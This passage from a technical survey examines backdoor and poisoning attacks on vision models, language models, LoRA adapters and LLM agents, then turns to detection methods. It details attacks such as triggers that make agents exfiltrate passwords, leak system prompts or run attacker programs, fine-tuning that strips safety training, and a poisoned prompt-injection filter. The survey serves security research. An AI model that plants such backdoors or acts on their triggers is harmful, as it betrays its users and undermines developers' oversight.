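An attacker usually needs access to the digital file to add a faint pattern. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) points out that most backdoor research assumes the attacker can edit a picture after it is taken. This assumption is realistic for a website where anyone can upload files, but much less so for a car. Noise can also hide a faint pattern, as it did in the Poison-then-Hide tests on aerial photographs.

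The trigger can be extremely small if the attacker controls the file. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors in a ResNet-18, an old model, that made it label pictures as "hen". A nine-pixel pattern, a single pixel and a toy each worked as triggers 99% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.4 percentage points from 69.1%. The trigger still has to stand out from the victim's usual pictures, so a white pixel would not work in photographs of the Arctic.

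If the trigger is a natural property of the input, the attacker may not have to modify the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's text classifier labelled any film review that mentioned a certain director as positive, regardless of who wrote the review. The errors caused by weight surgery on a face recognition network likewise depend only on who is in the photograph.

Such a property has to be rare. If a share r of ordinary inputs has it, a backdoor that always works can lower clean accuracy by up to r. Suppose one visitor in 200 wears the sunglasses that trigger a backdoor. A test set of 1,000 photographs would contain about five people wearing them, and accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point, which is easy to miss. But a gate that checks 10,000 people a day would make about 50 mistakes in that time, and somebody would probably investigate.

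Artificial triggers seem much less likely to go off by accident. When Abad and colleagues slightly altered pictures to make backdoored networks give any wrong answer, the target class was among the least common results. For one backdoor, whose trigger slightly warps the picture, only about 1% of the altered pictures were classified as the target class. Ordinary pictures are therefore close to several class boundaries but usually not to the backdoor. But the alterations were deliberate, so they are only indirect evidence about accidental triggering in camera images.

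Some attacks don't need a trigger in the input. For example, the poisoned vehicle classifier in the first section mistook nearly all trucks for cars. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after deployment, but also can't choose when the errors happen. A victim who checks accuracy on each class will find the errors.

### Objects in front of a camera

Wenger and colleagues tested whether everyday objects could serve as triggers. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They fine-tuned the last layers of three face-recognition networks on data in which a quarter of the pictures showed the trigger and were labeled with the wrong name. The table gives attack success rates for four of the objects. A model without a backdoor scored about 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten people.

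| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape on the face | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The earrings also lowered clean accuracy the most, to 63% on DenseNet. The problem was their position rather than their size, since two small face tattoos worked well, and success on VGG16 rose to 99% when the researchers edited the earrings onto the face. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered success from 99% to 81%, and moving the bandana off lowered it from 98% to 72%. The networks responded little to the edges of the picture, like the face network in the third section, which barely responded to patterns in the corners.

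Networks trained on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas responded to the real objects about as well as to the digital ones, so the attacker doesn't need to photograph people wearing the trigger. Blur, compression and noise did little to stop either trigger from working, even when they noticeably lowered the classifier's accuracy.

However, the attack needs a lot of poisoned data, which Wenger and colleagues put at 15% to 25% of the training pictures. In a harder test, the attacker supplied pictures of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and poisoned a quarter of those pictures. Sunglasses still worked every time, but white tape worked only 68% of the time. The networks tested are old, and ten volunteers are too few to show how well the triggers would work on the public.

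Physical triggers also create practical problems for an attacker. *FIGhost* (2025) notes that a sticker on a traffic sign affects every vehicle that passes, and that somebody has to go back to remove it. Its attack instead uses fluorescent ink that glows under ultraviolet light. An attacker has more control in face recognition, because they can wear the trigger and take it off. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, consider triggers such as green sunglasses and a red hat.

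### How exact the trigger has to be

A trigger that differs from the one used in training may not work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* that some defences rely on this by altering every picture before the model classifies it. But the match doesn't have to be exact. Real sunglasses and bandanas set off the backdoors that Wenger and colleagues had trained with digital ones.

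A network learns a trigger more easily when it looks the same in every picture than when it is computed separately for each one. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the training data, the success rate was over 30 percentage points higher with shared patterns than with per-picture patterns. When the poisoned pictures had correct labels, two attacks with per-picture patterns succeeded only 0.9% to 2.2% of the time.

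Zhu and colleagues suggest using a natural attribute, such as a hairstyle, as the trigger. The attribute changes different pixels in each picture, which makes the pattern hard to spot, and the change can be large without looking suspicious.

Several different patterns may also open the same backdoor. Abad and colleagues looked for alternative triggers by altering each picture x to maximise

−(loss for the target class) + β (f(x) · d)

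The first term favours the target class, and the second favours a shift along the backdoor direction. A CIFAR-10 network with a patch as its trigger assigned the target class to 99.8% of the altered pictures, compared with 97.3% of pictures with the patch itself. Two repair methods then reduced the original triggers' success rate in CIFAR-10 networks to 7–21%, but new alternative triggers still succeeded 63–87% of the time on the repaired networks.

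These results don't establish that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. The researchers computed a separate change for each picture and allowed every pixel to change by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels. An ordinary targeted attack, without the second term, succeeded 99.9% of the time on the same kind of network. On Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded slightly more often than the guided search, at 93% against 89%. Such attacks can also succeed on networks with no backdoor, so some of the successes may be unrelated to the poisoning. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show whether an attack used the backdoor.

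### Why optimised triggers last longer

An attacker can invent a trigger, such as a white square, or compute one that already has a strong effect on the extractor. A simple inequality shows why the second kind can last longer. Let m be the lead of the correct class over the target class on an ordinary picture. Let n be the amount by which the trigger reduces that lead in an untampered model, and p the further reduction that the tampering adds. The trigger changes the answer when

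n + p > m

The lead on the toy stop sign is 2. Suppose a fixed patch and an optimised pattern each reduce that lead by 4, with n = 0 and p = 4 for the patch and n = 1.5 and p = 2.5 for the pattern. If fine-tuning weakens only the planted part, p, the patch stops working once half of p is gone, while the optimised pattern works until 80% of its p is gone.

Fine-tuning tends to preserve n because an optimised trigger uses directions to which the extractor already responds. The extractor uses many of those directions to recognise ordinary objects, so training on the victim's clean data favours keeping them. Clean data don't reinforce a response that only the trigger produces. Such a response can still survive, as the planted weight in the tampered head did, but full fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, so the trigger may no longer produce the feature that the planted weight depends on.

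The evidence mostly agrees with this explanation. Fine-tuning mostly erased the Poison-then-Hide backdoor when random noise or a wave pattern replaced the optimised trigger. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) optimised a trigger for a data-poisoning attack, and the attack still succeeded more than 85% of the time after three repair methods.

Feng and colleagues choose a pattern that minimises the average distance between the feature vectors of triggered pictures, using a public model as a substitute for the victim's. Triggered pictures of every class then end up close together, in a sparsely populated region between the classes. Since few clean pictures are there, a handful of poisoned pictures with the target label is enough to make the victim's model assign the region to the target class.

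On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded about 99% of the time with five poisoned pictures among 50,000. The next best attack succeeded 39% of the time at that rate, and the *BadNets* patch needed 7% of the data, or 3,500 pictures, to succeed more than 90% of the time. The attack was moderately successful when the trigger pattern made up 5% of the blended picture and worked almost every time at 20%.

In the same experiments, three convolutional networks reportedly lost 2 to 8 percentage points of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Ten poisoned pictures among 100,000 are very unlikely to have caused such large losses, so the clean and poisoned models probably also differed in some other way.

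### Fooling an untampered extractor

If n alone is greater than m, the trigger works without any tampering and is an adversarial example. The difference between a backdoor trigger and an adversarial example is therefore one of degree, and an optimised trigger can be close to the boundary. Knowing the extractor can be enough to find such a pattern, even without the victim's head, and many victims use a public extractor.

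Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, studied two attacks of this kind. In the first, the attacker knows the victim's training data and classes but not the victim's head. The attacker uses a substitute network and calculates each class's centroid (its average feature vector), then alters a picture to move its features away from the centroid of its own class and towards the others.

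The victims were separately trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10. The centroid attack, which could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 levels, lowered their accuracy to 10.6%. An ordinary attack that used the substitute network's head lowered it to 11.0%, so access to that head made almost no difference. The centroid attack also transferred to two other architectures, lowering their accuracy to 26.4% and 23.7%.

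In the second, "label-blind" attack, the attacker knows only the public extractor, not what the victim's classes are or how many there are. The extractor comes with its original head for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the attacker alters the picture until that head predicts a different class. The attacker hopes the same change in features will also cause an error in the victim's head.

Abdelkader and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier that the victim had built by training a head on a frozen ImageNet feature extractor. The attack raised the error rate from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so only about half of the increase came from the attack's choice of pattern. The attacker could not control which wrong class the classifier predicted.

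Later attacks gained that control. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, choose a picture r of the class they want and train a second network, G, to produce a faint change for each input x, so that

f(x + G(x)) ≈ f(r)

This is the feature-matching argument again, but with the published extractor f in place of a tampered one.

Lei and colleagues tested ten small extractors on three sets of photographs. When the attacker trained G on one set of animal photographs, the attack succeeded 95% to 99% of the time on average, depending on the victim's task. The success rate was lower, at 61%, when the attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures and the victim classified animals. On CLIP, the average for each victim task was between 89% and nearly 100%.

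The attack also still worked after full fine-tuning, with average success rates of 84% to 100% across six extractors. This is direct evidence that an extractor's existing responses can persist through retraining. However, the victims in this test fine-tuned on a small set of ordinary photographs, which may not have changed the extractors much.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors that use frozen extractors to identify AI-generated pictures. The attacker knows the extractor and trains a substitute for the unknown head. The table shows how often each attack made the detector misclassify a picture it had originally classified correctly. Because there are only two classes, any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants.

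| Frozen extractor | Features only | With a substitute head | Full knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Swin | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| DINOv2 | 28% | 56% | 62% |

In this test, the attacker trained the substitute on the same dataset as the victim. DINOv2 resisted the attack much better than the other two extractors, even when the attacker knew everything. Musso and colleagues think its training produces smoother responses to small changes, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

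Systems other than classifiers are also vulnerable. *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) describes attacks on video systems through a public extractor. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that altering the final features worked better against classification and image search, while disrupting the extractor's attention layers worked better against captioning and tasks that depend on fine detail.

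Defending a model against attacks can lower its accuracy on clean pictures. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite an earlier defence that lowered it from 82% to 69% while raising accuracy on attacked pictures from 36% to 62%. Their own method tries to avoid this loss by combining two extractors hardened against attack with a third trained only on clean pictures.

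### What tampering adds

The clearest benefit of tampering is that one trigger works on many inputs. Lei and colleagues replaced their per-picture changes with a single pattern for all pictures. The table gives average success rates on seven untampered extractors.

| Victim's task | One shared pattern | A separate change for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 100% |
| STL10 photographs | 76% | 100% |
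| Animals | 9% | 100% |

By contrast, BadEncoder's plain white square worked more than 98% of the time on all three of its main tasks. The one-bit attack on the last layer gives a closer comparison, because universal patterns did much worse on the same models without the changed bit.

An attacker who can tamper with the model also has more freedom over the trigger, and may be able to choose a single pixel or a pair of sunglasses. Without tampering, the attacker has to use whatever pattern the extractor happens to respond to. Tampering also allows more complicated planted behaviour. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's classifier for two-digit numbers had one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them, so the wrong answer depended on both the trigger and the number in the picture. Each trigger worked about 95% of the time.

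Tampering may add little reliability if the attacker can edit each file, because per-picture changes already work almost every time on many extractors. The attacker has more to gain from tampering when the input passes through a camera. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed patterns around the edges of traffic signs on an untampered classifier. With full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded nearly 80% of the time, and less often at greater distances. Wenger and colleagues' sunglasses did better, but on a different task and at close range, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of tampering.

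To get these gains, the attacker has to reach the model, its data or its code before deployment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore consider an ordinary pixel-pattern backdoor a weaker attack than a universal adversarial pattern with the same effect. If a service accepts uploaded files, as a content moderator or a detector of fake pictures does, anyone who knows which public extractor it uses can prepare files to fool it, even if the extractor is trustworthy. Tampering is a greater concern where the attacker can't compute a change for each picture, such as at a gate with a camera, or where other people supply the inputs.

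## Do language models and their adapters have the same weakness?

Text classifiers built on pretrained language models have the same weakness as image classifiers because they have the same two parts. Models that write text are also vulnerable, but the victim usually keeps the original output layer, and the planted error is a passage of text or an action instead of a wrong class. Ordinary further training weakens many of these backdoors but doesn't reliably erase them.

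### Rare words in text classifiers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The layers above combine the embeddings into a feature vector for the whole text and pass it to the victim's head.

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig tampered with BERT so that rare, meaningless words would still act as triggers after the victim had fine-tuned every weight. A common word would make a poor trigger, because ordinary texts would set off the attack and fine-tuning would overwrite the word's embedding. Training directly changes a word's embedding only when the word appears in the training data, so a trigger word absent from the victim's data has an embedding gradient of zero, like the planted head weight whose feature was zero on every clean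 picture.

The attacker exploits this by giving the trigger word the average embedding of words that indicate the target class, such as "great" for positive film reviews. As a simple example, suppose the feature vector is the sum of the embeddings. "Awful" has the embedding (2, 0), "film" has (0, 0), and the attacker gives the trigger word (0, 2), the same as "great". The head's rows are (1, 0) for negative and (0, 1) for positive.

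| Text | Feature vector | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| awful film | (2, 0) | 0.12 |
| awful film, trigger word once | (2, 2) | 0.50 |
| awful film, trigger word twice | (2, 4) | 0.88 |

In a real network, the new embedding isn't enough, so the attacker also trains the other weights to minimise

L_b + λ max(0, −g_b · g_c)

where L_b is the backdoor loss and g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor and clean losses, as in the earlier section on full fine-tuning. The second term is a penalty that applies when clean training would weaken the backdoor. In a test with unusually disruptive fine-tuning, the new embedding alone made the classifier call 39% of negative reviews positive. The training alone achieved 51%, and the two together 63%.

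The next table gives label flip rates under standard fine-tuning. The attacker had either the victim's fine-tuning data or public data for a similar task.

| Task | Clean model | Attacker has the victim's data | Attacker has similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic posts | 7.3% | 100% | 97% to 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 58% | 61% |

Accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than one percentage point. The spam attack with similar data was much easier to notice because it lowered the score on clean emails from 99.0 to 68.8. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is harder to disguise because it contains so many obvious signs of spam. In the toy example, this would be a text that repeats "awful" too many times for two trigger words to outweigh.

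The trigger can also be a real name, like the film director's in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. When Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, the classifier labelled every negative review containing them as positive, and its accuracy on clean data was 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to make its reputation look better.

### Triggers tied to fixed feature vectors

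The BERT attacker has to know roughly what the victim's task will be. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, removed this requirement with an attack called NeuBA. They trained the extractor so that any input x with trigger t gets a fixed vector chosen in advance:

f′(x with t) = v_t

The vector doesn't stand for any class until the victim trains a head, which then gives it whichever label scores highest. With two classes, the label depends on the sign of

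(w₁ − w₂) · v_t + (b₁ − b₂)

If a task has two classes and the biases are equal, the vectors v and −v must get opposite labels, so an attacker with a trigger for each vector can reach either class. This doesn't work for tasks with many classes. Zhang and colleagues used six triggers with widely separated vectors to make it likely that each label would be produced by at least one of them.

After full fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on three text tasks and 100% on three image tasks, all with only two classes. These figures are for the best trigger for each label. The label a trigger produces can change if the victim retrains from a different random start, so the attacker would need to query the finished classifier to find out what each trigger does.

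The attack also depends on rare triggers. When Zhang and colleagues used trigger words that appeared in the victim's data, the average success rate on spam fell below 20%. An image network with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales features during training, tended to give all six triggers the same label, so the attacker could not produce the other label on two of the three image tasks.

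BERT and the other models in these two studies are now old and small. The reason a rare word's embedding survives fine-tuning still applies to newer models that look up embeddings in a table, but the attacks' success rates may be different.

### What changes when the model writes text

A chatbot writes one token at a time. Its output layer scores every token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks the next token. The output layer is in effect a head with one row of weights per token. A fine-tuned chatbot normally uses the same vocabulary as the original, so the victim has no reason to replace this layer. An attacker who publishes the original model therefore controls both the extractor and the head.

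To produce a passage chosen by the attacker, the model has to pick many correct tokens in a row. If each correct token has a probability of 0.99, the model produces a 20-token passage in full 82% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to 12%. A small drop in token probability can therefore prevent the model from completing a long planted passage, while a classifier's answer stays the same as long as the target class still has the highest probability.

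On the other hand, a single success can do more harm when the target is an agent, which is a language model connected to software that carries out its output, for example by running commands or sending emails. A backdoor that works 5% of the time could be enough to steal a company's passwords, although it would be of little use for fooling a camera.

Success rates are also easier to interpret when the target is an unusual passage, since an untampered model would almost never write it. Experiments that target behaviour ordinary models sometimes show, such as complying with harmful requests, need an untampered model for comparison.

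The trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word. Language models encode the position of each token so that they can tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *MetaBackdoor*. They poisoned the fine-tuning data with inputs of the chosen length paired with wrong answers. In four models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, the backdoor worked on more than 96% of inputs that met the length condition.

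Wen and colleagues tested what the model was responding to by changing only the position numbers of short inputs (30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold of 90). Adding the same number to every position had no effect. Tripling the spacing, so that a 40-token text spans about as many positions as a 120-token one, raised the share of inputs assigned to the target class from 24% to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens.

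The same kind of trigger can make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. The tampered model repeated system prompts that were not in its training data, so it must have learned to copy the current prompt rather than repeat a memorised one. In another test, the trigger was the length of the conversation, so an innocent user could activate it by continuing to talk. The model produced a command to email the conversation to the attacker in 75% of 32 trials with more than 700 tokens, compared with 1% of 100 trials with fewer than 500.

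Using long inputs as the trigger is convenient for the attacker but makes the attack easier to detect. Long inputs are far more common than odd stickers or meaningless words, so a victim who tests the model on long inputs is likely to see the planted behaviour.

### How much clean fine-tuning erases

Simple backdoors in generative models often fade quickly. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three small models that made them respond with a refusal to film reviews containing a trigger. The victim then fine-tuned the models on clean data in two rounds, first on film reviews, the task the attacker had targeted, and then on mathematics and programming.

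| Model | Backdoor | On release | After film reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Simple | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Simple | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Simple | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| All three | Designed to persist | 100% | 100% | 99% to 100% |

The persistent version uses a trigger chosen so that clean training tends to support the backdoor rather than weaken it. The result in the last column also depends on the clean film reviews that the victim mixed into the second round of training so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier task. Preserving a skill this way can also preserve a backdoor attached to it. Without the clean film reviews, the attack's success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 88% to 81%.

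The system-prompt backdoor partly survived fine-tuning on an unrelated task. Wen and colleagues planted it using programming data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. When the input was long enough, the model still leaked its system prompt about 40% of the time. Its accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

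Language models can carry dormant behaviour as well. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, call their attack FAB. An image version of it was one of the weaker rivals in the Poison-then-Hide tests. The original needs no trigger in the input, because the fine-tuning itself activates the behaviour. If θ is the model's weights, the attacker minimises

λ₁ L_normal(θ) + λ₂ L_bad(ft(θ)) + λ₃ L_bad(θ + ε)

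The first term keeps the released model close to a normal one. In the second term, ft(θ) is the model after a short simulated fine-tuning, and L_bad is low when that model shows the planted behaviour. The third term adds random noise ε to the weights and requires the behaviour to still appear, so that the attack doesn't depend too closely on the simulation.

In one experiment, the attack planted a habit of mentioning a fast-food brand in answers to unrelated questions. The table shows how often the tampered models did this after fine-tuning. Untampered models did it at most 0.1% of the time after the same fine-tuning.

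| Victim's fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Programming | 11.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Medical questions | 48.3% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning on general instructions probably kept the behaviour dormant because it directly trains the model to answer the kind of question used in the test. Fine-tuning on the other datasets mostly doesn't change those answers. A victim who fine-tunes a model for medicine and then tests it only on medicine might never see the advertisements.

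Gloaguen and colleagues' results vary a lot with the victim's choices, although they describe the attack as robust to those choices. In repeated runs on medical questions, the average rate with Llama was 43.6%. It fell to 8.8% when the victim trained a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, and to 0.6% when the victim doubled the learning rate. Five times as much training lowered it only to 31.1%.

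In another experiment, researchers tampered with models so that fine-tuning would remove their safety training, which ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken in untampered models. Before fine-tuning, the untampered and tampered versions of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters both complied with less than 5% of harmful requests. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the untampered version complied with 24% and the tampered one with 95%.

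The attacker didn't need to know the victim's data. Simulating fine-tuning on general instructions worked better than simulating it on the victim's own dataset. Poison-then-Hide, by contrast, needed a fairly accurate guess about the task. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the repeated simulations take a lot of computing, and the tests covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

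### Agents trained in several stages

Developers often turn a downloaded language model into an agent in two stages. The model first learns to imitate examples of completed tasks (supervised fine-tuning), then attempts tasks itself and receives a reward for good results (reinforcement learning). Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested how each stage affects a backdoor in an agent that fixes software. The trigger was a comment in the code, meant to make the agent run a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

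They used 100 situations with the trigger and let the agent respond once to each. The table shows how often it issued the command.

| Model size | On release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the erasing happened during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, the rate at which the largest model issued the command rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This increase amounts to six cases in 100, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would happen again. The agent never issued the command in 100 matching situations without the trigger.

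The two stages also differed in length and data, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is gentler in general. A careful developer might also have noticed that the tampered version of the largest model was worse at programming. It solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks on release and 4.7% after both stages, while the untampered version solved 33.7%.

An attacker can strengthen a backdoor to survive this process. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strengthened backdoor still worked 76% of the time after both stages, and the final agent solved as many tasks as the one with the ordinary backdoor.

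Later training can also change what a trigger does. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter agent that can manage files, send emails and transfer money. The defender installed a second backdoor with a known trigger, hoping to overwrite the unknown one, instead of using ordinary clean fine-tuning. Across 115 experiments, there were four possible outcomes for the original backdoor.

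| Outcome for the original backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56% |
| Rerouted: its trigger now causes the new backdoor's action | 19% |
| Fully persistent | 15% |
| Partly surviving | 10% |

Suppose an agent has a backdoor that makes it delete a file when one city is mentioned, and the defender adds another that makes it create a calendar entry when a different city is mentioned. After rerouting, mentioning the first city also makes the agent create a calendar entry instead of deleting a file. Someone who tested only for deleted files would conclude that the backdoor was gone, although the model still responds to the trigger.

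When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two places or two languages, the original action never fully persisted. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model had learned to react to both triggers with the same phrase before acting, so training it to follow that phrase with a new action also changed the old backdoor. Models with two to four original backdoors were more resistant, and installing another erased only 36% of the original ones.

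### Poisoned adapters

Adapters can carry backdoors too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned LoRA adapters that turn a language model into a security filter. The filter classifies text meant for another AI system as either harmless or containing hidden instructions to hijack that system. The backdoor makes the filter label an attack as harmless when the text begins with a reference to a certain internet standard.

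The table shows how the attack on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters improved as Lelle added poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546 examples.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

A version with 7 billion parameters needed less poison, reaching 58% attack success with five poisoned examples. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the size of the adapter on the smaller model cut average attack success to 53% but barely changed clean accuracy, because the smaller adapter still had enough capacity for the task but too little for a fully reliable backdoor.

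The model learned a slightly different trigger from the one the attacker had used. It responded to references to any standard in the same series 96% of the time, but to similar references to other organisations' standards only 17% of the time, so its trigger was apparently the abbreviation that names the series. A Llama model trained on the same trigger phrase learned to respond to its first word, "per", and let through 90% of attacks that began with that word. An attacker can't fully predict which part of a phrase will become the trigger, and ordinary text containing that part could set off the backdoor.

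Checking the base model against its maker's published fingerprint doesn't protect against a backdoored adapter, because the base model is genuine. In Lelle's experiments, the victim merges the adapter with the base model and uses the result without further training, so they don't measure how long the backdoor would last under fine-tuning. Victims who train their own adapter avoid the risk of a malicious download, but poisoned training data can still plant a backdoor. Wen and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on poisoned data in the *MetaBackdoor* experiments and measured an attack success rate of 100% at all three adapter sizes they tried.

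### Poison in the pretraining data

An attacker can also poison a language model's pretraining data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted this way survives the clean training that normally follows. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then used clean supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer.

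The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the harm can change after the model is trained. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path that includes a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so its staff could set off the backdoor with a routine request.

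| Model size | Success with company name in a path | Success with rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures don't mean that the largest agent ran the malicious command 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts for each trigger and ran the agent 32 times on each prompt. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 runs produced the command. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a prompt counts is

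1 − (1 − p)³²

With p = 0.08, this is 93%. A result of 92.7% could therefore reflect an average success rate per run anywhere from about 8%, if all prompts are equally vulnerable, to about 93%, if the trigger always works on some prompts and never on the rest.

Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for estimating the danger over many encounters, but it overstates the danger in any one of them. The results also can't be compared directly with those for the software-fixing agents, which had one attempt per situation. If those agents had 32 attempts and a single success counted, their 20% success rate could become anything from 20% to 99.9%.

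The control tests leave little doubt that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without it never produced the command. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of runs. That would be no more than about 2% of prompts if a prompt is counted when any of its 32 runs produces the command. Poisoning did not affect general ability. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

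Clean fine-tuning helped this backdoor work. Right after pretraining, the success rate was low because the model hadn't yet learned the format agents use to issue commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format, and the success rate with the company name rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the software-fixing agents, however, the attacker had already trained the malicious command in the agent's own format, so supervised fine-tuning could only preserve or weaken it.

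The form of the poison mattered. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact gave the 92.7% result, whereas imitation conversations that demonstrated the link gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training replaces learned response patterns more easily than it corrects a false claim that is absent from the clean data.

A share of 0.1% is roughly half a million documents, all of which would have to get through the developer's filters. With only 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and in a run with 20 times as much poison the string worked on only 0.8%, so chance had a large effect. Hu and colleagues didn't test such small amounts with the company name, which was by far the more effective trigger.

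The attack worked better on larger models with both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Nobody has published a test of this attack at that scale. Commercial developers often add a training stage on carefully selected data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and it is unknown how this stage affects the backdoor.

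## Can the victim find or remove the tampering?

The victim can sometimes find or remove the tampering, but not reliably, so replacing a suspect part is usually safer than inspecting it. Existing methods detect many well-studied backdoors, and a few repairs remove them almost completely. But most of the defences that Jin and colleagues tried on Poison-then-Hide failed, and some suppressed the backdoor only until the next round of clean training.

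Jin and colleagues tested seven defences, mostly on ResNet-50 models that sort aerial photographs into 45 classes. Some look for a trigger, one screens each input, and others change the model's weights.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the error. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they search for a small pattern that would act like one. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, repeats this search for every class. It takes clean pictures and adjusts a pattern together with a mask, which determines the pixels that the pattern covers. For class k, it minimises

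average loss with k as the label + λ × size of the mask

The loss is small when the pattern makes the classifier output class k, and the second term penalises large masks. The pattern usually has to cover much of the picture for an ordinary class, but a small pattern is enough for a class with a planted patch.

The method then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small:

anomaly score = |mask size − median size| / (1.48 × median absolute deviation)

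Suppose the masks for seven classes cover 40, 38, 42, 45, 36, 41 and 5 pixels. The median is 40, and the median distance from it is 2. The last mask is 35 pixels below the median, so its class scores 35 / (1.48 × 2), or about 12. Defenders usually treat a score above 2 as suspicious.

Neural Cleanse needs a finished classifier, because an extractor alone has no classes to test. DECREE examines the extractor itself by searching for a pattern that makes the feature vectors of many different pictures point in almost the same direction, as BadEncoder's trigger does. In Jin and colleagues' version, the cosine between the vectors has to reach about 0.99, and the extractor counts as tampered if the pattern covers less than 10% of the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, 10% is a square about 71 pixels wide.

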